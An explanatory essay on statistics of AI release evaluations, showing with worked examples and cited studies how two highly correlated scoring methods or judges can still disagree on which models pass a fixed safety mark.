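# Why highly correlated AI evaluations can disagree about which models pass

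## Evaluation scores, pass marks and correlation

Developers test AI models before releasing them, and some of those tests decide whether a model is released. The simplest such test summarises a model's behaviour as one number, such as the percentage of risky requests it responds to safely, and sets a pass mark. The number depends on both the model and the evaluation method, which is the full scoring procedure, including the questions, the prompting, the number of attempts each model gets and the scoring rule. Anyone who changes one of these needs to know whether the new method agrees with the old one. The usual evidence is a correlation coefficient, but two methods can correlate almost perfectly and still pass different models.

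The table shows this happening to twelve imaginary models. Their scores were chosen to have round averages so that readers can check the arithmetic. Each score is the percentage of a model's responses that were safe, and a model passes at 90 or above.

| Model | Score, method A | Score, method B | Verdict, A | Verdict, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 67 | fail | fail |
| 2 | 76 | 75 | fail | fail |
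| 3 | 81 | 78 | fail | fail |
| 4 | 85 | 84 | fail | fail |
| 5 | 88 | 85 | fail | fail |
| 6 | 89 | 88 | fail | fail |
| 7 | 91 | 88 | **pass** | **fail** |
| 8 | 92 | 91 | pass | pass |
| 9 | 93 | 89 | **pass** | **fail** |
| 10 | 95 | 93 | pass | pass |
| 11 | 97 | 96 | pass | pass |
| 12 | 99 | 98 | pass | pass |

The two methods rank the models in nearly the same order. The only differences under method B are that models 8 and 9 trade places and models 6 and 7 tie. But six models pass under A and only four under B. Models 7 and 9 pass only under A, so their release depends on which method the developer used.

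### What a correlation measures

The Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. For each model, take the distance of its A score from the A average (88) and the distance of its B score from the B average (86), and multiply the two. Model 1 contributes −18 × −19 = 342, and the twelve products add up to 850. Dividing by the square root of the two sums of squared distances, multiplied together, puts the result on a scale from −1 to 1:

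r = 850 / √(828 × 886) = 0.992

Models 7 and 9, the two in dispute, contribute 21 of the 850, so the correlation comes almost entirely from models that clearly pass or clearly fail.

The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, with tied models sharing the average of their ranks. Here it is 0.991. Because it ignores the distances between models, it can differ from the Pearson correlation. *DR-Arena* (2026), an automated test for AI research agents, reports both correlations for six models against a leaderboard based on human votes. Spearman is 0.94, which for six models means that one neighbouring pair has swapped places. Pearson is only 0.74, so the gaps between the models match much less closely than their order.

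Neither formula includes a pass mark. If the developer in the constructed example lowers the pass mark from 90 to 82, the two methods agree on all twelve models, but the correlations don't change.

Changing the pass mark can change many verdicts while barely changing the ranking. *EverydayBench* (2026) tests AI agents on everyday digital work, and a run at a task passes if it scores at least 85% overall and no part of the scoring rubric falls below a minimum. The paper also tries other cutoffs. With the standard cutoff, 31.72% of all runs pass. Lowering it to 75% raises that share to 53.86%, and raising it to 95% cuts the share to 7.38%. The ranking of the agents by pass rate changes much less. At cutoffs from 75% to 90%, its Spearman correlation with the standard ranking is at least 0.94. The exact cutoff therefore matters fairly little for finding the best agent, but it matters a lot for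 deciding whether a given piece of work was good enough.

### Counting the verdicts instead

A more direct way to compare two methods is to ignore the scores and count verdicts.

| | Pass under B | Fail under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass under A | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Fail under A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Raw agreement is the share of models that both methods classify the same way: 4 + 6 = 10 out of 12, or 0.83. Some of that would arise even between methods that had nothing to do with each other. A passes half the models and B a third, so two unrelated methods with those pass rates would both pass a model 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 of the time and both fail it 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 of the time, for a chance agreement of 0.50. Kappa (in full, Cohen's kappa) takes this out:

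kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.83 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.67

Kappa is 1 when the verdicts always match and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance. A widely used rule of thumb labels values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement, but its inventors based that label on their opinion, and it would do little to reassure the developer of model 7.

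The correction matters most when nearly everything passes. Suppose each method had failed just one model, and not the same one. Raw agreement would still be 10 out of 12, but chance agreement would be 0.85 and kappa would drop to −0.09, because the methods never fail the same model. It makes sense to print all four counts in the two-by-two table, since raw agreement alone hides that difference and kappa alone hides how many models are in dispute.

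### Why benchmarks come with correlations

Verdicts are easy to count, but many evaluations come with a correlation instead, mostly because their creators were asking a different question. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models, and the creators of a new one need evidence that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, call the usual procedure benchmark agreement testing. Creators run a set of models on the new benchmark and on an established one, then correlate the scores or the ranks. High agreement is evidence that the new benchmark captures a similar ability, or that a cheaper version can replace an expensive original. Creators who want to show that they are measuring something new look for low agreement. Users can consult the same figures when choosing between benchmarks.

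*YourBench* (2025) generates exam questions automatically from source documents, and was used to imitate seven subjects of MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test. Average scores on the imitation and the original ranked eight models in the same order, giving a perfect Spearman correlation. *YourBench* presents this as strong support for the validity of its method in judging relative capability. However, individual scores matched poorly. When the same models were compared subject by subject, giving 56 pairs of scores, the Pearson correlation was 0.38.

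Nor does a correlation, once published, stay put. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compared several benchmarks with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, over 23 models. Arena-Hard, one of those benchmarks, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.905, which is still high. But every benchmark of this type in the comparison agreed less well with the leaderboard than its creators had reported at release. (The figure also depends on which models go into it: Perlitz's group found that two benchmarks often agree over a wide range of models and disagree about the top few.)

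Rank correlation is reasonable for building a leaderboard, because a leaderboard orders models and rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match. A release decision depends on whether one model meets a fixed pass mark, and need not involve other models. If every available model were unsafe, a perfect ranking would still put one of them at the top.

The pass mark also has to suit the new scale, and rank agreement doesn't show where to set it. In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build cheap substitutes for two expensive coding benchmarks. The main goal was to preserve the ranking of ten models, but they also scored the substitutes for accuracy, because a benchmark can rank models correctly while shifting or compressing all their scores. Of the ten substitutes, the one with the highest Spearman correlation (0.588, still not high) gave scores that averaged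 22 percentage points above the original's. With the original pass mark, it would probably pass models that the original would fail.

### Which side of the mark is the safe side

In the twelve-model example a high score is good, but on a test for a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, a model must score below the pass mark to be cleared. Suppose the same twelve pairs of numbers were success rates on dangerous tasks, and clearance required a score under 90. Method A would now clear six models and method B eight. Models 7 and 9 would still be in dispute, and raw agreement and kappa would not change, but B would now be the more lenient method instead of the stricter one. Anything that lowers scores, such as clumsy prompting or too few attempts, makes a test of safe behaviour harder to pass and a test of dangerous capability easier.

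It is clearer to name errors by their consequences than by whether the score was too high or too low. A false pass clears a model whose true score is on the unsafe side of the pass mark, and a false fail stops a model whose true score is on the safe side. A model's true score is the average it would get over all the repeats of the evaluation that the evaluator would accept as equivalent, which no single run reveals. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) makes the same distinction in a mathematical model of release decisions, treating acceptability as a property of the candidate model that tests detect only imperfectly. Pollanen also points out that the common rule "every test must pass" protects against false passes but not against false fails.

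If two methods are meant to measure the same property against the same standard and they disagree about whether a model passes, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. If models 7 and 9 are unsafe, method A has produced two false passes, and if they are safe, method B has produced two false fails. If the methods measure different properties, both verdicts may be right, and the developer has to decide which property matters for release.

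There is a more basic objection to calling verdicts "false". *Standard Setting, Cut-Scores, and Incorrect Decisions* (2011) is an exchange between two specialists in educational testing, James and Stone. James asks for the proper term for the stability of pass-fail decisions and suggests "false positives" and "false negatives". Stone replies that setting a pass mark is a judgement about what someone who passes must have mastered, and that no statistic can replace that judgement. This seems right about where the mark should go, but it does not remove measurement error. Once an evaluator has set the mark at 90, a model with a true score of 88 can still score 91 by chance.

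### Verdicts on models and verdicts on responses

AI researchers often use kappa, usually to evaluate a judge, which is a language model or classifier that scores another model's responses. They compare the judge's verdicts with gold labels, which are trusted reference judgements that mostly come from human experts. For example, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 judges by kappa on three benchmarks and finds that ten of them move at least four places in the ranking from one benchmark to another. In studies like this, each verdict applies to a response or a pair of responses, whereas a release decision applies to a whole model.

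*JoyFrontBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that build web pages, reports agreement on individual criteria separately from correlation between problem scores. Its automated judge and its human reference gave the same verdict on 83.47% of 726 criteria, for a kappa of 0.651. Adding up the verdicts into a score for each problem gave a Pearson correlation of 0.807 and a Spearman correlation of 0.766. The agreement figures are almost the same as in the twelve-model example, where r was 0.992. This similarity is a coincidence, since the criteria and the problem scores are different objects, but it is a reason not to infer either kind of figure from the other.

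A judge's kappa on individual responses does not determine whether it reaches the right verdict on a model, because kappa does not record whether the judge's errors raise or lower the model's score. Suppose the pass mark is 90% and a model gives 1,000 responses, of which 910 are safe, so it should pass. One judge gets 100 responses wrong, calling 50 safe ones unsafe and 50 unsafe ones safe. Its kappa against the gold labels is only 0.39, but the errors cancel and the model still passes with 91%. A second judge gets only 20 wrong and has a kappa of 0.89, but all 20 are safe responses that it calls unsafe, so the score falls to 89% and the model fails.

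### Why licensing examiners got there first

Medical boards and bar examiners faced the same problem decades before AI developers did, because they must license or refuse each candidate. An employer with three vacancies can rank the applicants and take the top three. This would work well in the twelve-model example, because the same three models come top under methods A and B. A licensing board has no fixed number of places, so a ranking does not settle where it should stop. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, draw this contrast between hiring tests, which may rank people, and licensing exams, which have to support the claim that a candidate meets a minimum standard. A false pass may put an incompetent surgeon in an operating theatre, while a false fail excludes a competent one and leaves the public with fewer competent surgeons.

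Much of the early statistical argument came from schools, where teachers had to decide whether a pupil had mastered a unit and could move on. In 1972 Hambleton and Novick, in *Toward an Integration of Theory and Method for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, argued that correlation was the wrong tool for judging such tests. They cited an extreme case from an earlier writer, in which all the pupils get similar scores on two versions of a test. The results replicate almost perfectly, but the correlation is close to zero because the pupils' scores hardly differ. Correlation can therefore be low even when all the verdicts agree, just as it can be high when they differ. Hambleton and Novick suggested using the proportion of pupils who would get the same decision on two equivalent tests. This idea is now called classification consistency, and it has since become part of professional standards. The American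 testing standards, quoted by Margolis and colleagues, state that for licensing exams "the consistency of decisions on whether to certify is of primary importance".

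## How much pass-fail disagreement a given correlation allows

In the twelve-model example, the two methods had a correlation of 0.992 and disagreed on two verdicts. Other data with the same correlation could produce no disagreements, or almost as many as there are models. There are none when every model scores far from the pass mark. But if nearly all the models score just above the mark under one method and just below it under the other, the methods disagree on almost every verdict, and a few excellent and terrible models can still keep the correlation high. Estimating disagreement from a correlation therefore requires an assumption about how the scores are spread.

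The standard assumption is that the two scores follow a bivariate normal distribution. Under this distribution, each method's scores form a bell curve. Among models with the same score on method A, the scores on method B form a narrower bell curve, whose centre changes linearly with the A score. A second assumption is that both methods pass the same share of models, so neither is stricter.

### A pass mark at the median

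The simplest case is a pass mark at the median, so that half the models pass under each method. Then

share classified differently = arccos(r) / π

where arccos(r) is the angle, in radians, whose cosine is r. The result usually carries the name of Sheppard, who published it in 1899, although Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, credit Stieltjes with an earlier version.

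There is a short geometric proof, which O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, include in a set of lecture notes. Measure each score in standard deviations from its average, so that the pass mark is zero. Then split the B score into a part that the A score predicts and a remainder:

B = r × A + √(1 − r²) × E

Here E is a standard normal variable independent of A. Each model can be plotted as a point, with A on the horizontal axis and E on the vertical axis. Because A and E are independent normal variables with the same spread, the points form a round cloud that is equally dense in every direction from its centre. Method A passes the models to the right of a vertical line through the centre. Method B passes the models on one side of another line through the centre, tilted from the vertical by the angle arccos(r). The two methods disagree about the models between these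 lines, which lie in two opposite wedges. Each wedge takes up arccos(r) of the full circle of 2π, so together they contain a fraction arccos(r)/π of the models.

At r = 0.90 the angle is 25.8 degrees. Two such wedges cover 51.7 degrees out of 360, or 14.4% of the cloud. The same calculation for other correlations gives:

| Correlation r | Angle between the lines | Classified differently | Kappa |
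|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60.0° | 33.3% | 0.33 |
| 0.73 | 43.1° | 24.0% | 0.52 |
| 0.80 | 36.9° | 20.5% | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 14.4% | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 10.1% | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 4.5% | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 1.4% | 0.97 |

Pass-fail disagreement falls slowly as the correlation rises. Near r = 1, it is roughly proportional to the square root of 1 − r, so halving it requires closing three quarters of the gap between r and 1. Reducing disagreement from 14.4% to 7.1% requires raising the correlation from 0.90 to 0.975, and reducing it to 1% requires a correlation of about 0.9995.

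This also makes the usual two decimal places rather coarse. A published correlation of 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, so the disagreement could be anything from 5.5% down to 3.2%. The same sensitivity affects programs that compute these probabilities. *The Bivariate Normal Integral via Owen's T Function* (2023) warns that when r is close to 1 and the two cutoffs nearly coincide, a small rounding error can cause a much larger error in the result.

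Sheppard's formula also gives the share of pairs of models that the two methods put in opposite orders, because the difference between two models' scores is also bivariate normal, with the same correlation and a median of zero. At r = 0.90, the methods disagree about the order of about one pair in seven. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. Xu's group gives its expected value under normality as (2/π) arcsin(r), which is 0.71 at r = 0.90 and equals the kappa for a pass mark at the median. A Pearson correlation of 0.90 in one paper and a Kendall's tau of 0.71 in another may therefore represent the same amount of agreement.

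For the twelve-model example, the formula gives a disagreement rate of 4.0%, or about half a model. The methods actually disagreed on two models, partly because method B is stricter than method A, while the formula assumes they are equally strict.

### Strict and lenient pass marks

If the pass mark rises until only 10% of models pass under each method, it sits 1.28 standard deviations above the average. In the picture, both lines move out from the centre by that distance and still cross at the same angle, but the wedges now lie where the cloud is thinner, so fewer models fall into them.

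The exact share comes from a formula in *The Bivariate Normal Integral via Owen's T Function* for how fast the probability that both scores fall below their cutoffs changes with r. Adding up that change from the actual correlation to a perfect one, where all disagreement has gone, gives

share classified differently = (1/π) ∫ exp(−h² / (1 + cos t)) dt, for t from 0 to arccos(r)

where h is the distance of the pass mark from the average in standard deviations. With h = 0 this is Sheppard's formula again. With h = 1.28 and r = 0.90, the exponential stays between 0.42 and 0.44 over the whole range, so the answer is slightly under 0.44 × 14.4%. It comes to 6.2%. For 1,000 models:

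| | Pass under B | Fail under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass under A | 69 | 31 | 100 |
| Fail under A | 31 | 869 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is 93.8%, up from 85.6% with the pass mark at the median. But chance agreement has risen from 0.50 to 0.82, so kappa is (0.938 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.65, down from 0.71. Of the 100 models that pass under A, 31 fail under B, compared with about 14 in 100 at the median. Raw agreement rose because of the 869 models that fail under both methods, most of which were never close to passing.

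A safety test is more likely to have the opposite pattern, with most candidates passing and a few failing. The bell curve is symmetric, so the same numbers apply with the words "pass" and "fail" swapped. Method A now stops 100 models out of 1,000, and method B clears 31 of them. A developer who replaced A with B could truthfully report 94% agreement between the two methods while releasing nearly a third of the models that A would have stopped. (B would also stop 31 models that A clears, so the total number of releases would not reveal the change.)

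The rarer a verdict is from one method, the less often the other method agrees with it. This table shows how often B reverses A's rarer verdict. In the safety case, that is the share of models stopped by A that B clears.

| Correlation r | 50% get the verdict | 10% get it | 1% get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 24% | 51% | 70% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 44% | 62% |
| 0.90 | 14% | 31% | 46% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 22% | 33% |
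| 0.99 | 5% | 10% | 15% |

If two tests correlate at 0.90 and each fails only the worst 1% of models by its own scores, the second passes almost half of the models that the first fails. No correlation below 1 removes this problem. O'Donnell and Tan state a theorem about correlated strings of bits that also applies to normally distributed scores. If two methods have correlation r and each gives a certain verdict to a share p of models, then at most a fraction p^((1−r)/(1+r)) of the models that get the verdict from one method also get it from the other. This upper bound is loose (89% at r = 0.90 and p = 10%, where the true figure is 69%), but it falls to zero as p does.

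### What a correlation is worth in a decision

Personnel psychologists faced a version of this problem in the 1930s. An employer who knows only that a test correlates 0.50 with job performance can't work out what share of the people hired with it will do well. In 1939 Taylor and Russell published tables that give this share. The tables assume a bivariate normal distribution and need three inputs: the validity coefficient (the correlation between the test and later performance), the base rate (the share of applicants who would do well if all were hired), and the selection rate (the share of applicants the employer hires).

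With a validity of 0.50 and a base rate of 50%, hiring at random gives 50% good employees, hiring the top half by test score gives 67% (again by Sheppard's formula), and hiring only the top tenth gives 84%. A modest correlation can therefore be very useful to an employer who can be selective.

A test with a validity of 0.50 is much less useful to a developer who has to accept nearly every model. Suppose that 90% of models are safe and the developer releases the best-scoring 90%. The test screens out only about a third of the unsafe models, so the share of released models that are safe rises from 90% to just 92.5%. A test with a validity of 0.90 screens out 69% of the unsafe models and raises that share to 96.5%, which still leaves about one unsafe model in every 29 released.

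These figures also require a correlation with the outcome itself. Taylor and Russell's employer could measure this by waiting a year to see how the new staff performed. AI developers more often have a correlation with another evaluation. The tables then give the share of passing models that would also pass the other evaluation, which may have its own faults.

Slides from the Personality Project, a website on personality research, tie the tables to a statistic called phi, which is the Pearson correlation between the verdicts themselves when a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. For methods A and B with 10% passing, it is the share passing under both, minus the share expected by chance, divided by a scaling factor:

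phi = (0.0689 − 0.10 × 0.10) / 0.09 = 0.65

The scores correlate at 0.90, but the pass-fail verdicts made from them correlate at only 0.65. The verdict correlation equals kappa here, as it always does when both methods pass the same share of models.

In their 1957 book, *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions*, Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser argued that a test is worth how much it improves the results of decisions over the best that could have been made without it, minus the cost of testing. A validity coefficient can't measure this because it stays the same whatever the selection rate, the base rate or the consequences of a mistake. By this standard, a second evaluation that never changes a verdict adds nothing to a release decision, however accurate it is. An evaluation that correlates at 0.99 with the existing one could still be well worth running if the few verdicts it changes were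 wrong.

A different line of work asks when one score can stand in for another. American colleges accept two rival admissions tests, the ACT and the SAT, and want to convert between them. Dorans (1999), in *Correspondences Between ACT and SAT I Scores*, proposed judging such conversions by

reduction in uncertainty = 1 − √(1 − r²)

The square root is the width of the narrower bell curve described earlier, which is the standard deviation of B scores among models with the same A score divided by the standard deviation of B scores among all models. At r = 0.50, knowing one score reduces the uncertainty about the other by only 13%. The reduction is 50% at r = 0.866, 56% at 0.90, 69% at 0.95 and 86% at 0.99. Dorans thought a score was unlikely to be a valid substitute for another unless it reduced the uncertainty by at least half. The ACT and SAT totals, with a correlation of 0.92, achieved a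 reduction of about 60%. Dorans called any such cutoff "arbitrary, but it may or may not be capricious".

Cronbach and Gleser's approach can make the same correlation look far better. In their simplest case, where the benefit to an employer rises in a straight line with performance and the number of hires is fixed, the gain from testing is proportional to r. A test with a validity of 0.50 then delivers half the gain of a perfect test, although it removes only 13% of the uncertainty about any one applicant. These figures are compatible because an employer who hires hundreds of people cares about their average performance, and errors in both directions largely cancel. A developer deciding on one model can't average out errors this way, so Dorans's measure seems more relevant to a release decision.

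Even so, a minimum correlation of 0.866 is too low for that purpose. Since 0.866 is the cosine of 30 degrees, two methods with exactly that correlation disagree on one model in six (30/180) when the pass mark is at the median. If each method fails 10% of models, the second passes 36% of the models that the first fails.

Dorans's measure also assumes a conversion by regression, which pulls each predicted score towards the average. Conversion tables for tests usually match the averages and standard deviations of the two scales instead. *Quantifying Error and Uncertainty Reductions in Scaling Functions* (Moses, 2014) derives the equivalent measure for these tables, 1 − √(2(1 − r)). The two measures differ little at high correlations. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (2026), a reference chapter on educational testing, gives 0.875 instead of 0.866 as the correlation that halves the uncertainty.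 At r = 0.50, however, the converted score removes no uncertainty, and below that it is a worse guess than the average.

Moses also separated the conversion error into noise and real differences between the tests. The data came from a reading test and a maths test, each with two score scales to link. The scales were fairly free of noise, with reliabilities above 0.9, but the two scales for each test correlated at only about 0.8. More than half of the conversion error came from differences in what the scales measured, which longer tests would not have removed. The same would hold for two AI evaluations that cover different risks. Adding questions to each makes its own score more precise, but the two can still disagree about the same models.

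### Converting from Spearman, and when the scores are not normal

Anyone who has both sets of scores can count the disputed verdicts and needs no formula. The formulas are for readers who have only a published correlation, and with AI benchmarks this is often a Spearman correlation. Under normality it converts to a Pearson correlation by

r = 2 sin(π × Spearman / 6)

which is the large-sample relation in Xu's paper, turned round. A Spearman correlation of 0.90 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.908, and the two never differ by more than 0.02. Arena-Hard's Spearman correlation of 0.905 with Chatbot Arena becomes 0.913, for example. If someone set a pass mark at the median of each, about 13% of models would get different verdicts, or three of the 23 in that comparison.

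The small number of models also makes the correlation uncertain. Xu and colleagues give the variance of a Pearson correlation, which implies a standard error of about (1 − r²) / √(n − 1) for n models. With 23 models and r = 0.90, the standard error is 0.04. Correlations one standard error below and above 0.90, at 0.86 and 0.94, give expected disagreements of 17% and 11%. This calculation assumes that the 23 models are independent, and several versions of one model provide less information than the same number of independent models.

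The conversion also provides a rough check on normality, because the Spearman and Pearson correlations should be close in a large normal sample. DR-Arena reports a Spearman correlation of 0.94, which would imply a Pearson correlation of about 0.945 if the scores were normal, but it reports a Pearson correlation of 0.74. With only six models, this gap could be due to chance, but it would still be unwise to use either number in Sheppard's formula.

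The formulas can still apply to bounded scores, such as percentages, even though scores bunch together near the limit and make the distribution lopsided. Stretching a scale without reordering the scores doesn't change which models pass, as long as the pass mark moves with it, and it doesn't change rank correlations. If some stretching of each scale would make the two scores jointly normal, a reader can convert the Spearman correlation to the corresponding Pearson correlation and use the formulas as before.

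Using the Pearson correlation of the original scores would overstate the disagreement, because transforming normally distributed scores nonlinearly can only lower that correlation. *Calculating correlation coefficient for Gaussian copula* (2016) works out how the underlying and Pearson correlations are related for several distributions. The difference is small for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, where an underlying correlation of 0.90 appears as 0.89. It can be larger for strongly skewed scores. If the logarithms of the scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an underlying correlation of 0.90 appears as 0.85, and Sheppard's formula gives 17.7% disagreement instead of the correct 14.4%.

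Families of models cause a more serious problem, because rescaling the scores can't turn two separate clusters into one joint normal distribution. Suppose half the models belong to an older family that averages 50 on both methods and half to a newer family that averages 90. Within each family, the standard deviation is 5 and the two methods' scores are unrelated. The overall correlation is still 0.94, entirely because of the gap between the families. With a pass mark of 90, the older models all fail and each method passes a random half of the newer ones, so the methods disagree on a quarter of all the models. The formula that assumes a normal distribution gives only 8.7% for this correlation and pass rate. With a pass mark of 70, the formula overestimates disagreement instead. It gives 11%, but the methods practically never disagree because no model scores near 70.

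Model families can also differ in how their A scores relate to their B scores. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* describes a similar difference among students: conversion tables between the ACT and SAT differ for men and women, largely because maths made up 25% of the ACT total and 50% of the SAT total. If two safety evaluations weight cyberattacks and medical advice differently, the relationship between their scores could likewise differ for a developer whose models are unusually good at refusing requests about one of them. A single correlation across all developers would then misstate how much the evaluations disagree about that developer's models.

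A saturated benchmark, on which nearly every model scores close to the maximum, is an extreme case of clustering. Suppose 95 models average 98 with a standard deviation of 1, with no relation between their scores under the two methods, and five weak models score about 50. The correlation across all 100 models is 0.991, but without the five weak models it would be about zero. At a pass mark of 98, the methods disagree about nearly half of the models, while Sheppard's formula gives 4.3%. Dorans noticed the same thing at the top of the SAT's 200-to-800 scale, where even another edition of the same maths test would be of little use for predicting which students scored higher among those with at least 750 in maths.

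## Differences in strictness that correlation cannot detect

The formulas in the previous section assume that both methods pass the same share of models. In practice, one method is often stricter than the other, and a correlation coefficient can't detect this.

Suppose a developer replaces every B score with c + d × B, where c is any constant and d is positive. The average changes in the same way, so each score's distance from the average becomes

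(c + d × B) − (c + d × average B) = d × (B − average B)

The constant c has disappeared. The factor d multiplies both the top and the bottom of the formula for r, so it cancels and r stays the same. The Spearman correlation stays the same too.

The pass mark, however, stays at 90 while the scores move. This table shows three changes to method B in the twelve-model example.

| Change to method B | Correlation with A | Models passing at 90 | Models in dispute with A |
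|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.992 | 4 | 2 |
| Subtract 5 points from every score | 0.992 | 2 | 4 |
| Mark a tenth of each model's safe responses as unsafe (0.9 × B) | 0.992 | 0 | 6 |
| Give half credit for unsafe responses (50 + B/2) | 0.992 | 9 | 3 |

The third row could come from a bug and the fourth from a generous scoring rule. The number of passing models ranges from none to nine across these two rows, but the correlation stays the same.

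### Measuring agreement in points

Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare measuring instruments. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (1986), by the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman, criticised the habit of testing a new instrument by correlating its readings with those of an old one. One of their examples is the caliper that measures fat under the skin by pinching a fold, which contains two layers of fat. The full reading and half the reading correlate perfectly, but a doctor who confused them would be wrong by a factor of two. When one method's readings are plotted against the other's, the correlation is perfect if the points lie on any rising straight line, but the methods agree perfectly only if the points lie on the line where both readings are equal.

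Bland and Altman proposed analysing the differences between the two readings instead. They calculated limits of agreement, which lie 1.96 standard deviations above and below the average difference. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall between these limits. Their worked example compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The readings correlated at 0.94 and the average difference was only about −2 litres a minute, but the limits of agreement ran from about −80 to 76 litres a minute, too wide for clinical use.

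In the twelve-model example, the A score minus the B score is 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The average difference is 2.0 points and the standard deviation is 1.13, so the limits are

2.0 ± 1.96 × 1.13 = −0.2 to 4.2

A developer can compare these figures with the pass mark. A model that scores 95 under A should pass under B, because its B score is unlikely to be more than 4.2 points lower. A model that scores 89 under A should fail under both. The only models in real doubt are those that score from 90 to 94 under A. These are models 7, 8 and 9, and two of them fail under B.

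With so few models, the limits are uncertain. Each has a standard error of roughly √(3/n) times the standard deviation of the differences, or 0.56 here, so the upper limit could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0 to 5.5. The method also assumes that the differences are about the same size across the scale. *CESBench* (2026), a test of security engineering for small connected devices, includes a check of this assumption. It looks for a trend in the gap between an AI judge's scores and a human rater's as models improve. Across 11 models, the correlations between gap and score were −0.28 and −0.08 for two types of task, and neither is distinguishable from zero with so few models.

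In 1989 the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed a single number that falls when two methods differ in level or spread, the concordance coefficient:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of A + variance of B + (average of A − average of B)²)

The covariance is the average product of the two distances from the averages. Concordance equals r when the two methods have the same average and the same spread, and is closer to zero otherwise. It reaches 1 only if every model gets identical scores. Multiplying the top and bottom by twelve allows the sums from the first section to be used again:

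concordance = (2 × 850) / (828 + 886 + 12 × 2²) = 0.965

Concordance detects large differences in strictness, falling to 0.74, 0.53 and 0.63 for the three altered versions of method B. But the concordance between A and B is 0.965, which would look excellent in a paper, even though a third of the models that pass under A fail under B. The offset has little effect because its square, 4, is small compared with the variances in the formula, which are about 70. Those variances are large because of the models far from the pass mark, which also account for most of the correlation. The limits of agreement are more useful for a release decision because they are in points, like the distance to the pass mark.

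Since B scores 2 points lower on average, the developer could lower B's pass mark from 90 to 88. Models 7 and 9 then pass under both methods, but model 6, with 89 under A and 88 under B, now passes only under B. The number of disputed models falls from two to one, and kappa rises from 0.67 to 0.83. No other pass mark for B would do better, because models 6 and 7 have the same B score but lie on opposite sides of A's pass mark, so one of them is always in dispute. The difference in strictness therefore caused one of the two original disagreements, and scatter caused the other.

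### Judges that rank alike and score differently

Some of the clearest evidence on strictness in AI evaluation comes from studies that keep the responses fixed and change only the judge, so any difference in scores comes from the judge.

Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026), in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, gave 18 models 879 prompts in Bengali and English that asked for harmful help. Claude Opus 4.7 judged all 15,822 responses, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged them again. The attack success rate, which is the share of responses judged at least partly harmful, was 53.6% under Claude and 50.0% under Gemini. The models' individual rates under the two judges had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.981. Kappa on single responses was 0.787, which together with the overall rates implies that the judges disagreed about roughly 1,700 responses. Claude alone called about 1,130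 of these unsafe, and Gemini alone about 560. Disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel within each model's rate, which helps explain why the correlation is so high.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) repeats this exercise with nine models on cybersecurity tasks and finds almost no difference in strictness. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of 437,508 verdicts (kappa 0.99), and no model's score differed by more than 0.22 points between them. They probably agreed so often because many of the tasks have definite answers, whereas "partly harmful" is a matter of opinion. But the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.98, the same as in the Bengali study, so that number alone could not show which pair of judges was interchangeable.

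Islam and colleagues give each model's rate only for the Claude judge, so we can't tell how many models' verdicts the 3.6-point gap between the Bengali judges would change. If Gemini had scored every model exactly 3.6 points lower, the number would depend on the limit for passing. No model would change status at a limit of 50% unsafe responses, two would at 40%, and four would at 72%, where several models are close together.

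The study allows an exact count for two scoring rules, one that treats both partly and fully harmful responses as unsafe and one that treats only fully harmful responses as unsafe. Across the 18 models, the unsafe-response rates under the two rules have a Spearman correlation of 0.94.

| Clear a model if its unsafe rate is below | Cleared, counting partly harmful | Cleared, counting only fully harmful | Models that change status |
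|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 20% | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 50% | 7 | 18 | 11 |

Someone who deliberately switched from one rule to the other would presumably choose a new limit, but replacing a judge risks changing the rule without anyone noticing.

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) reports a larger gap between two judges in a study of 79 models. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to break its safety rules. One judge was a program that counted an attack as successful unless the response contained one of 30 refusal phrases or was nearly empty. The other, GPT-4o-mini, decided whether the response gave substantive help. The models' attack success rates correlated at 0.86 and their ranks at 0.87, but the average rate was 51.3% under the first judge and 22.6% under the second. The average gap per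 model, ignoring its direction, was 28.8 percentage points. This is almost exactly the difference between the two averages, so the phrase-matching judge must have given practically every model the higher rate. Helm and colleagues reasonably conclude that their ranking-based results hold under either judge, but a fixed limit on the attack success rate, such as 35%, would be much easier to meet under GPT-4o-mini.

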